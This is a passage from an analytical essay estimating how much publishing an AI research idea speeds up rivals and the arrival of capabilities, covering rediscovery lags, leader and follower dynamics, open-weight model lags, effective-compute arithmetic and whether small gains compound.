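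A list like this shows that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often. If the 148 cases came from 1,000 important discoveries, about 15% were known to have been made independently by more than one person. If they came from 10,000, the share would be about 1.5%. Ogburn and Thomas collected only simultaneous discoveries, not a sample of all discoveries, so their list doesn't show which figure is closer.

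Other errors can raise or lower the count. Describing discoveries loosely produces more pairs, since two inventors of "the telegraph" may have built quite different machines. The record also misses some pairs because, as Merton pointed out, researchers stop early once someone else publishes. But this point makes his thesis hard to test, because he can count a second discoverer as confirmation and, when none turns up, say that the first publication put the others off.

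Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein identified teams of biologists that were already close to finishing work on a protein's structure when a rival published first. They could do this because biologists deposit their structural data in a public archive, usually before the paper comes out, and the archive records the date. Most of the beaten teams published anyway, though their papers received fewer citations. This is much better evidence than a list of famous coincidences, because it includes people who would otherwise have been forgotten.

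Still, the sample consists only of races, so it can't show how many discoveries had no second team. It also comes from a field where the open problems are obvious to everyone. A biologist doesn't need a new idea to know that a certain protein has no published structure. Many AI problems are like this. In 2020, anyone trying to sell a language model could see that it ought to follow instructions, and several groups had reason to work on that. Other results begin with a question that few people would have thought to ask, and for those the protein structure record would underestimate the rediscovery lag.

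### AI agents as researchers

All of this evidence comes from a time when people did the research. AI agents can now write code, run experiments and adjust a method based on the results, so a rival could search for an idea with many copies of a model working in parallel. If that works, lags from 2020 or even 2024 overestimate how long a rival would take to find an idea today.

Agents should shorten the copying lag most, because a published method gives them a clear specification and a result to check against. They should also help with reproduction, since a lab that knows a secret method exists can have agents try many candidates at once. The effect on rediscovery depends on how much of the delay was engineering. Suppose a rival would have needed nine months to decide that an idea was worth trying and three months to make it work. If agents make the engineering three times faster, the total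 falls from 12 months to ten. It falls further if easier experiments also make the rival willing to try ideas it would otherwise have dismissed.

Standard tests of AI agents mostly miss that first stage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and put less emphasis on generating research ideas and choosing between them. Even systems that do well on benchmarks may not make real research much faster, because people still have to fit them into their work and experiments need computing power. There are some signs of progress on choosing ideas, however. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

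Kirgis and colleagues came closer to a direct test with *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. The test was easier than rediscovery in one respect, because the agents didn't have to think of the question. Two cases are very few, and labs have since released stronger models.

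More recently, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact had a similar experience. It hoped to speed up its own work by building a scaffold, which is software that guides a model through a series of research tasks. *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that the scaffold did not make the team's researchers more productive, but did reveal some of the ways automated research fails. A small organisation's experience may not carry over to a frontier lab, which has far more computing power and can train models for the purpose. But frontier labs are often the rivals that matter most for the rediscovery lag, and outsiders see little of how well their internal systems work.

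The evidence justifies shortening the copying lag considerably, the reproduction lag somewhat, and the rediscovery lag by an amount that nobody can yet estimate well. The rediscovery estimate may also need a wider range. If most labs use a few similar models to suggest ideas, they may all find the same results quickly and all overlook the same others, which could make both near-immediate rediscovery and very long delays more likely.

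### Making an estimate

An estimator can combine this kind of evidence in four steps: count the teams working on similar problems, look for cases where others almost found the idea, check whether the necessary tools existed, and give a range for how long others would have taken. For example, if OpenAI had kept o1 entirely secret, with no press reports and no preview, how long would another developer have taken to produce a similar reasoning model?

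The count of nearby teams should include only those with the ability and some reason to try. In hindsight, the table of releases gives six: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, Moonshot, xAI and Anthropic. All six could build such a model once they knew it was worthwhile, but it is much less clear whether all of them were already searching. A team estimating this in advance would have to rely on published papers, job advertisements and conversations with people at other labs, and the Gopher case shows how much those sources can miss.

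Near-misses help show which teams were searching for the idea and which were only capable of finding it. In February 2024, DeepSeek published a paper on training a language model to do mathematics, which included the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1. In July, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning to find formal mathematical proofs. In August, researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind published a study of how to use extra computing power while a model is answering. At least two of the six teams were therefore close. There is less public evidence from before September 2024 about the other four.

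The question about tools helps explain why nobody had succeeded earlier. If all the tools had existed for five years and six capable teams had been working in the area, their failure would suggest that the idea was hard to find. For reasoning models, the tools were a strong language model, a working reinforcement learning system, and a supply of problems with answers that a computer can check. Several of the six teams had only recently trained a strong enough model, so their failure to find the idea before September 2024 is weak evidence of a long lag.

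To turn this into a range, suppose that each searching team has the same chance *h* of finding the idea in any month, independently of the others. With *n* teams, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* months is (1 − *h*)ⁿᵗ. Setting this equal to one half gives the median time to rediscovery. A working model also takes time to train and test, and since the quickest follower needed about two months with the news, two months is a reasonable amount to add. The median lag, in months, is then:

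| Chance per team per month | Six teams searching | Two teams searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 36 |
| 3% | 6 | 13 |
| 6% | 4 | 8 |

The monthly chance is a judgement. A figure of 3% gives a team working alone about a 30% chance of success within a year, which seems fair for labs that had already published closely related work. If we use 3% and consider it equally likely that six teams or only two were searching, the median lag is about eight months, with an 80% range of about three to 29 months. The upper end is high because, with only two teams, there is still a 23% chance that neither has the idea after two years.

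Someone who had looked only at the releases that followed o1, where the first rival appeared after two months, would not expect this range. The range also doesn't account for correlated replacement, which would make the lag longer.

Finding out how many teams are actually searching would narrow the range most. Going from six teams to two roughly doubles the median lag if the monthly chance is 3% or 6%, and nearly triples it if the chance is 1%. People who have recently moved between labs may know whether six or two is closer.

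## Who gains from a published idea, the leader or the followers

A single estimate of rediscovery lag leaves out large differences between developers. When a safety team publishes a method, a rival that has already been using it privately for a year gains nothing, one that was three months from finding it gains three months, and one with nobody working on the problem may gain several years, if it can use the method at all.

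A published idea that helps the frontier leader brings forward the date of the most capable system. One that helps a follower doesn't change that date, at least at first, but it narrows the leader's advantage. The leader then has a stronger reason to release quickly and less time for safety work before a rival overtakes it. More people also get the capability sooner, especially if the follower releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Someone who mainly fears losing control of the first very powerful system therefore has more reason to worry about ideas that help the leader than about ideas that help followers, and the reverse is true for someone who mainly fears misuse.

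### What leading labs already know

One reason to think followers gain most from a published idea is that leading labs keep some of their work secret. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report it released with the model in March 2023, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Labs have been more willing to publish safety research, even when it has commercial uses, partly because it does more good if others adopt it.

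If the team in the opening example works at the leading lab, the lab already has the idea and can gain little from publication beyond outside criticism and improvements. If the team works at a university, the leading lab may already have found the same thing, but outsiders usually can't check.

Labs also hold back finished models, as DeepMind did with Gopher. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It estimates a 114-day delay before Anthropic released Fable, assuming that Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026. During such a delay, the leader can apply what it learned from one model to the next, while its rivals don't know the first one exists.

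### What it takes to use an idea

A developer that reads about a method may still be unable to use it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that firms build it partly by doing their own research. A lab that already collects human ratings and trains large models with reinforcement learning might test a new version of RLHF in days, while a lab that does neither has to set up both first.

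*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) compared the cost and time of imitating 48 new products with those of developing them. The products came mostly from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked. Imitators usually had a product to study but no published account of how to make it, and they often had to set up manufacturing. A full description of a training method should therefore save an AI developer more than a third of the time.

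In a later survey of 100 American firms, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield found that at least some rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. If a follower's own researchers would need three years to find a method, but the follower would learn it from a new employee in nine months, publication brings the method forward by nine months at most. For each developer, the estimator should therefore compare the publication date with the date of rediscovery or leakage, whichever is earlier.

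*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. For example, in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The smaller developers could try to innovate faster, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is loosely called distillation.

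Copying is the route that publication helps most directly. If a new method doubles what everyone can do with the same hardware, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Copying closes the gap only if it helps smaller developers more, and according to the essay, it probably doesn't help them enough. Leading labs read the literature too, and researchers move between labs in both directions. Even a follower that learned a method on the day of a rival's release might need another three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works despite having access to other people's results, as Cohen and Levinthal would have expected.

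Leaders also have advantages. They can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Ideas such as the transformer are worth more in larger training runs, so the developer with the most hardware gains the most from them.

These are good reasons to doubt that followers can catch up by copying, but they don't show who gains more from a particular paper. A follower might save two months by reading about a method the leader already had and still be far behind because it has fewer chips. The essay's own examples show that copying can be quick. Besides the reasoning models that followed o1, the essay cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

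Epoch AI considers distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, the most promising route for smaller developers. It could cut the computing power they need several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. Distillation reduces the effect of publishing some safety methods. If a method makes the leader's model give better answers, a follower that trains on those answers gets part of the benefit without knowing the method. Keeping the paper private doesn't prevent this as long as the model is on sale.

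### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models are the followers that outsiders can measure best. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

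The measured lag of open-weight models depends on the date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. It was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model had appeared.

Computer attack skills are a separate case that matters for misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats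 the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for the newer GLM-5.3, so the narrowing may not have lasted.

Cloutier and colleagues find a much clearer narrowing across AI as a whole. By their measure, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which they count as the start of the period of AI agents. They measure how long open models take to reach a fixed target, whereas Epoch AI compares open models with a moving frontier. Both findings can be true if followers copy each advance faster than the last while leaders also advance faster.

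Two findings suggest that the real lags are longer. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that the gap on private benchmarks is almost twice the gap on public ones. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index to give 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers, and also gave more weight to practical tasks for agents. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, although the open model in that comparison had not yet been released.

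The other reason is that all these figures use release dates. Suppose the leader keeps a finished model private for four months and the follower for one. If the follower releases its model four months after the leader, it finished that model seven months after the leader finished its own.

An estimator can use these figures as a follower's starting position, but they don't show how much of the gap publication could close, because the gap also depends on chips, distillation and staff. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, though it doesn't explain how it reached that number. It attributes the growth to tighter controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation, neither of which depends on what safety teams publish.

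### Anthropic's methods in other developers' models

Two of Anthropic's early safety publications show what can be documented. In April 2022, Anthropic released a large set of human preference data, in which people had compared pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmfulness. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a method for replacing many human judgements about harmfulness. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. A model then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and the reinforcement learning stage uses these judgements instead of human ratings.

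Meta used Anthropic's preference data in Llama 2, an open-weight model it released in July 2023. Anthropic supplied about 166,000 of the roughly 2.9 million comparisons listed in Meta's paper, or about 6%. Meta said it used public datasets to get its reward models started while it collected its own comparisons, and then kept them because they did no harm. It eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own. Meta also used preference data released by OpenAI and Stanford. Anthropic's data probably saved Meta some time early on, but Meta could have started without it.

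Constitutional AI spread more widely. In its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google said it had produced safety training data using a method loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, with its own content policies as the principles. In July 2024, Alibaba reported building a dataset for Qwen2 on the same idea. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported using Constitutional AI to train DeepSeek-V3 on questions whose answers a computer can't check, with the model's own votes as the feedback. It said this had significantly improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations.

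DeepSeek is the clearest of these cases of spillover, because DeepSeek, a follower, says that a method developed for safety made its model better at answering questions in general. But it didn't publish a comparison with the best alternative, such as buying more human ratings, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many months the method saved.

These adopters were large companies with experienced research teams, as the idea of absorptive capacity would predict. Google, which was closest to the frontier, reported using constitutional AI after 12 months, Alibaba after 19 and DeepSeek after 24. The order is only weak evidence that leaders apply ideas first. Developers usually describe a method when they release a model that uses it, so any of them may have started much earlier, and developers that publish no details don't appear in the record. Smaller groups also benefited without applying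 the method themselves, because Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released their models' weights.

### An idea that helps only a follower

Suppose a leader will reach some level of capability in 12 months and a follower will reach it six months later. A safety team then publishes a method that the leader already has and that saves the follower two months. The new lead is the old lead plus the leader's gain minus the follower's gain. The table compares this case with three others.

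| Who gains two months | Leader arrives (month) | Follower arrives (month) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Follower only | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Leader only | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 16 | 6 |

If only the follower gains, the leader's lead shrinks by a third, from six months to four, but the date of the most capable system doesn't change. An estimator who looked only at that date would report no harm. If the follower releases open weights, the public gets the capability two months earlier. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. That time also falls to four months.

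The first row of gains assumes that the leader already has the method, but the team may not know whether it does. If there is a 70% chance that the leader has it, and the leader would otherwise gain two months as well, its expected gain is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 months. The expected lead is then 4.6 months.

The leader may also respond to a closer rival by bringing its next system forward. If there is a 25% chance that it does so by a month, the expected shift is about a week, even though the leader learned nothing from the method itself.

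The distance between the two developers matters even more. If the follower had been only one month behind, it would have arrived in month 13 without the paper and in month 11 with it. It would overtake the leader, and the most capable system would come a month earlier. Such close races are common. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, using Epoch AI's data, that the top place on the Capabilities Index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. When the gap is that small, a method that saves the runner-up two months can advance the frontier even if the leader already had it.

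## Converting an earlier idea into an earlier capability

The two months in these examples were illustrative. A developer that gets an idea eight months early rarely reaches the next level of capability eight months early, because without the idea it would still have bought more hardware and improved its other methods. The idea saves only the time those improvements would have taken to produce the same gain, and even that saving can end once someone else finds the idea.

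### The direct date shift

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A method that gets the same performance from half the hardware doubles effective compute. The formula below is simple arithmetic from four assumptions, not a published result:

- The idea multiplies effective compute by *g* as soon as the team publishes it.
- Apart from the idea, the natural logarithm of effective compute grows at a steady rate *r*.
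- Without publication, others would find the idea after the rediscovery lag *L*.
- With the idea, AI systems reach some capability threshold at time *t* after publication.

Suppose nobody else ever finds the idea. Without it, developers are short of the threshold by ln *g* on the logarithmic scale at time *t*, and ordinary growth makes up that shortfall in (ln *g*)/*r*. If others find the idea before then, they make up the whole shortfall at once and reach the threshold at time *L*, which is a delay of *L* − *t*. If they find it before time *t*, there is no delay. The date shift is therefore

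*D* = the smaller of (ln *g*)/*r* and *L* − *t*, but never less than zero.

For example, take an idea that multiplies effective compute by 1.5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. If methods also become 3x as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15x a year. The shift is then at most ln 1.5 / ln 15, or 0.15 years, which is about 1.8 months. With a lag of eight months, the median estimate for reasoning models, the results are:

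| Threshold reached with the idea (months after publication) | Date shift (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1.0 |
| 8 or later | 0 |

The lag doesn't affect the maximum shift for an idea of this size. If *L* were two years instead of eight months, the maximum would still be 1.8 months, but it would apply to thresholds reached over a much longer period. An idea that others would find within two years should therefore cause no direct shift in the arrival of a capability that is five years away.

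The size of the idea matters more. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x and very occasionally of about 10x. With growth of 15x a year, these would bring a capability forward by at most 0.8, 3.1 and 10.2 months.

### Effects that outlast rediscovery

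The zero in the last row applies only to the idea itself. By the time others would have found it, developers may already have built on it, earned money from it or used the time it saved them.

Suppose developers need a year of work with the idea to find an improvement worth another 1.5x. If the idea is published, they find the improvement in month 12; otherwise, they find it in month 20. Developers then reach some thresholds between those dates up to 1.8 months early, although the direct effect of the original idea ended in month 8.

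If each improvement leads to another, the whole line of research could stay eight months (*L*) ahead. The lasting shift would then be *L* multiplied by the line's share of growth in effective compute. For a line that supplies 5% of growth, the shift is 0.4 months, or about 12 days. This estimate is probably too high, because late starters can borrow from neighbouring work and run experiments on better hardware.

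Earlier sales also bring in money for chips, which a developer keeps after its rivals have found the idea. If the money buys 1% more training compute, it brings capabilities forward by ln 1.01 / ln 15 years, or 1.3 days. If everyone's computing power grows fivefold over the next year, the same chips will then add only 0.2%, or about a quarter of a day. The effect lasts longer if the extra sales keep raising investment each year, and publicity can attract much more investment than the extra sales provide.

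Publication also spares rivals the work of finding the idea. Suppose it saves them 20 researcher-years in a field of 5,000 researchers. That is 0.4% of the field's work for a year, or about 1.5 days. But growth in effective compute comes from both computing power and better methods. If computing power contributes a factor of 5 and methods a factor of 3, methods supply ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, of the growth, so the saved work brings capabilities forward by about 0.6 days.

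This figure assumes that the freed researchers are as productive as everyone else. If only 500 people do the research that advances the frontier and all the freed researchers are among them, the shift is about six days. This shift remains even after someone else would have found the idea, so for distant thresholds it may be all that remains of the technical effect.

### How fast methods improve

The 41% depends on the annual rate of progress in methods, which is hard to measure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure.

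The 60x figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The paper tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. This is a reasonable measure for developers who are catching up, because they can learn from the models that reached that level before them and train on their outputs, but it is much less informative about the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from.

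*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study that also divided the credit between scaling and algorithms, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.8x a year, or 22,000x in total from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to account for that total by removing known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computing power needed by less than 2x. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, the improvements accounted for 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the two changes whose value grows with computing power.

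For such changes, *g* varies with scale. By the study's extrapolation, replacing recurrent networks with transformers was worth about 77x at the computing budgets of 2017 and about 352x at those of 2023. A team that tests its method only on small models may therefore underestimate how much it will help a frontier lab. The estimator should use the value of *g* at the scale of the threshold.

Improvements also overlap. The ones the study tested gave a combined gain of 7.9x, although multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7x. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was about two-thirds of that product. If the 1.5x idea overlapped with other methods to the same degree, its maximum shift would fall from 1.8 months to 1.2.

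Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a still lower figure. He guesses that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have been worth less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data, methods for handling long texts, and hardware-specific engineering, whose gains eventually reach a limit. He also suspects that some estimates count the same gain as both better hardware and better methods. Byrnes says he is far from an expert, but his categories are useful because a safety method may fall into one that the efficiency studies barely measure.

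Byrnes places RLHF among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. An estimator can still ask how much more computing power a model without RLHF would need to do equally well, but the answer depends on the task. The multiplier was large for following instructions, where people preferred a small model with RLHF to a much larger GPT-3, but it may be close to 1 for a task that depends mainly on knowledge.

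The next table shows what each rate implies for the 1.5x idea and the 20 researcher-years, assuming in every row that computing power grows 5x a year. The 10x estimate covers methods of every kind and comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, as reported in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| Annual progress in methods | Maximum direct shift (months) | Methods' share of growth | Shift from freed labour (days) |
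|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (Byrnes, core algorithms only) | 2.6 | 14% | 0.2 |
| 2.1x (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 2.1 | 32% | 0.5 |
| 3x (the worked example) | 1.8 | 41% | 0.6 |
| 10x (Epoch AI, all methods) | 1.2 | 59% | 0.9 |
| 60x (MIRI, catching up) | 0.9 | 72% | 1.0 |

The highest rate is more than forty times the lowest, but the direct shift varies only about threefold because it depends on the logarithm of growth. The shift is largest when progress in methods is slow, since the rest of the field takes longer to make up for a missing idea. But slow progress also makes a 1.5x idea rarer. At 1.3x a year, such an idea would equal about a year and a half of the whole field's work on core algorithms. A team that claims to have found one should have good evidence.

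### Whether computing power or ideas set the pace

If computing power is the binding constraint, an extra idea or an extra researcher may change little. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. Between the best early model and the best late one, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, while progress in methods shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. On those figures, shared methods supplied only 19% of the combined growth, and the 20 researcher-years would bring capabilities forward by about 0.3 days.

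The 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates how fast the frontier moved. The best early model in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, but OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. Methods also mattered much more below the frontier, where the computing power the main developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. A published method may therefore do more to reduce the computing power needed for existing capabilities than to bring new capabilities forward.

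Computing power also limits research, because researchers need it for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can replace it, using the elasticity of substitution. This describes how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab with few chips can make up for the shortage with more careful thought. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have to wait for experiments.

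Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs had bought much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. Frontier models had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all.

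So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. Tom Davidson, whose summary of this debate Whitfill and Wu cite, has studied this question because it affects whether AI systems that do AI research could cause runaway progress. Those who doubt the bottleneck argue that good researchers can choose better experiments and learn from small ones. The findings on transformers are a reason for caution, because an idea whose value grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

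The data can't settle the matter because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, it could seriously distort them, especially the one based on frontier experiments.

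The dispute mainly affects how far the freed labour shifts the date. If researchers and computing power are good substitutes, the 20 researcher-years still bring the date forward by the full 0.6 days. If experiments are the bottleneck, the freed researchers add almost nothing, and the estimator should count the experiments that rivals no longer have to run. If those would have used 0.1% of the field's experimental compute for a year, avoiding them brings the date forward by about 0.15 days. The direct shift of 1.8 months remains in both cases, because a more efficient training method makes better use of scarce computing power.

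### An idea as large as reasoning training

Most safety methods probably give a gain nearer to 1.2x than to 10x, but a few ideas give much larger ones. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. It fitted a curve relating compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On a test of difficult science questions, this was about nine times as much as GPT-4o had used. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x.

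With *g* = 10, ordinary growth would need 10.2 months to make up for the missing idea. That is longer than the median lag of eight months, so the lag now limits how early a threshold can arrive. A threshold that developers could reach immediately with the idea would arrive eight months early, one they could reach after six months would arrive two months early, and one they could reach after eight months would not move. For an idea this large, where *L* falls in its range of three to 29 months greatly affects the result.

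The 10x figure is uncertain for other reasons too. Some of the gain came from letting the model write much longer answers, which takes more computing power every time someone uses it. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked. The date shift could therefore be many months for solving mathematical problems and close to zero for editing prose.

Reasoning training may also have sped up later progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several possible trends fit four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models.

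If the idea caused that change in speed, part of its effect would last after others rediscovered it. Suppose it doubles the speed. In the eight months before others find it, developers with the idea make 16 months' worth of progress at the old speed, while developers without it make eight. After rediscovery everyone moves at the doubled speed, so developers who lacked the idea need four months to make up that difference in progress, and every later threshold arrives four months early. If the idea triples the speed, the lasting shift is 5.3 months.

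These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate. Other things changed at about the same time, including how much labs spent on reinforcement learning. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and the fourth showed none. A lab that found the idea eight months late might also start with a larger training budget and quickly make up some of the lost time.

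### Whether small gains compound

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* claims that small steps of progress can have large consequences later. It illustrates this with an exponential curve on which a slight early increase brings the first lethal AI system much sooner. Rohin Shah pointed out that the increase in the graph was in fact large, equal to everything the rest of the field would achieve in a third to a half of the time remaining until catastrophe.

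Shah's main objection was mathematical. If capability *C* grows exponentially, then d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, and compounding does not increase the date shift. Suppose capability starts at 100 and doubles every year, and a discovery raises it immediately to 110. Ten years later it is 112,640 instead of 102,400, so the gap has grown from 10 to 10,240. But the field is by then moving about a thousand times as fast, so it covers the larger gap in the same 50 days it needed for the smaller one.

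Conjecture answered that if a discovery brings in $2 billion of investment now, compounding at 20% a year, it will be worth much more after ten years. The sum would be about $12.4 billion. However, if the field began with $100 billion growing at the same rate, it would have $619 billion by then, and the extra money would still add only 2%. At that growth rate, an extra 2% puts the field about 40 days ahead, both at the start and after ten years.

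Shah is right about exponential growth. Another commenter agreed, but thought early gains might matter more if growth were hyperbolic, meaning fast enough to reach infinity at a finite date. We can check this with the equation d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^(1+*a*), where *C* is effective compute. Growth is exponential when *a* = 0, faster than exponential when *a* > 0, and hyperbolic in its simplest form when *a* = 1.

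Shah's rule, that a sudden gain saves the time the field would have needed to make the same progress, still works in this model. But under hyperbolic growth, the same percentage gain saves more time if it comes early, when progress is slower. A 10% gain saves about 11 months if it comes ten years before the curve becomes vertical, and about one month if it comes one year before.

Rediscovery also no longer removes the whole effect. While only the developers in the world with publication have the idea, their extra capability speeds up the rest of their research, and they keep that progress. The shift that remains for later thresholds is *L*(1 − *g*^(−*a*)). For the 1.5x idea and a lag of eight months, this gives:

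| Growth | *a* | Lasting shift (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly faster | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Much faster | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2.7 |

In the hyperbolic case, a modest idea that others would have found within eight months still brings every later capability forward by almost three months. Conjecture's conclusion would then be partly right, though an exponential curve does not support it.

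The lasting shift appears only if more capable AI itself speeds up AI research. An upward-bending curve is not enough evidence of this, because progress can also accelerate when investors provide more money each year. If that is the cause, and they would have provided the money anyway, an early idea produces no lasting shift.

Better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of this feedback. Their total elasticity is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when existing methods become 1% better, with staff and computing power held fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help. If it is exactly 1, progress is exponential, and if it is below 1, progress slows unless outside inputs keep growing.

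Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the total passes 1 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below 15%. But they also expect the feedback to strengthen as models improve.

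If the total is below 1, a head start in methods can shrink over time, whereas Conjecture feared it would grow. The head start is a fixed amount of research, which a growing field can complete in less time. If outside inputs triple the pace of research every year, a nine-day head start shrinks to three days after one year and to one day after two years.

The 9% leaves out some of the feedback that publication could affect. Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which more capable AI earns more money to buy more computing power, but they don't include it in their calculation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that when organisations share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. A team deciding whether to publish should therefore consider the feedback across all the developers who would use its method, because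 it could be stronger than the feedback inside the team's own company.

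## Counting attention, legitimacy and money

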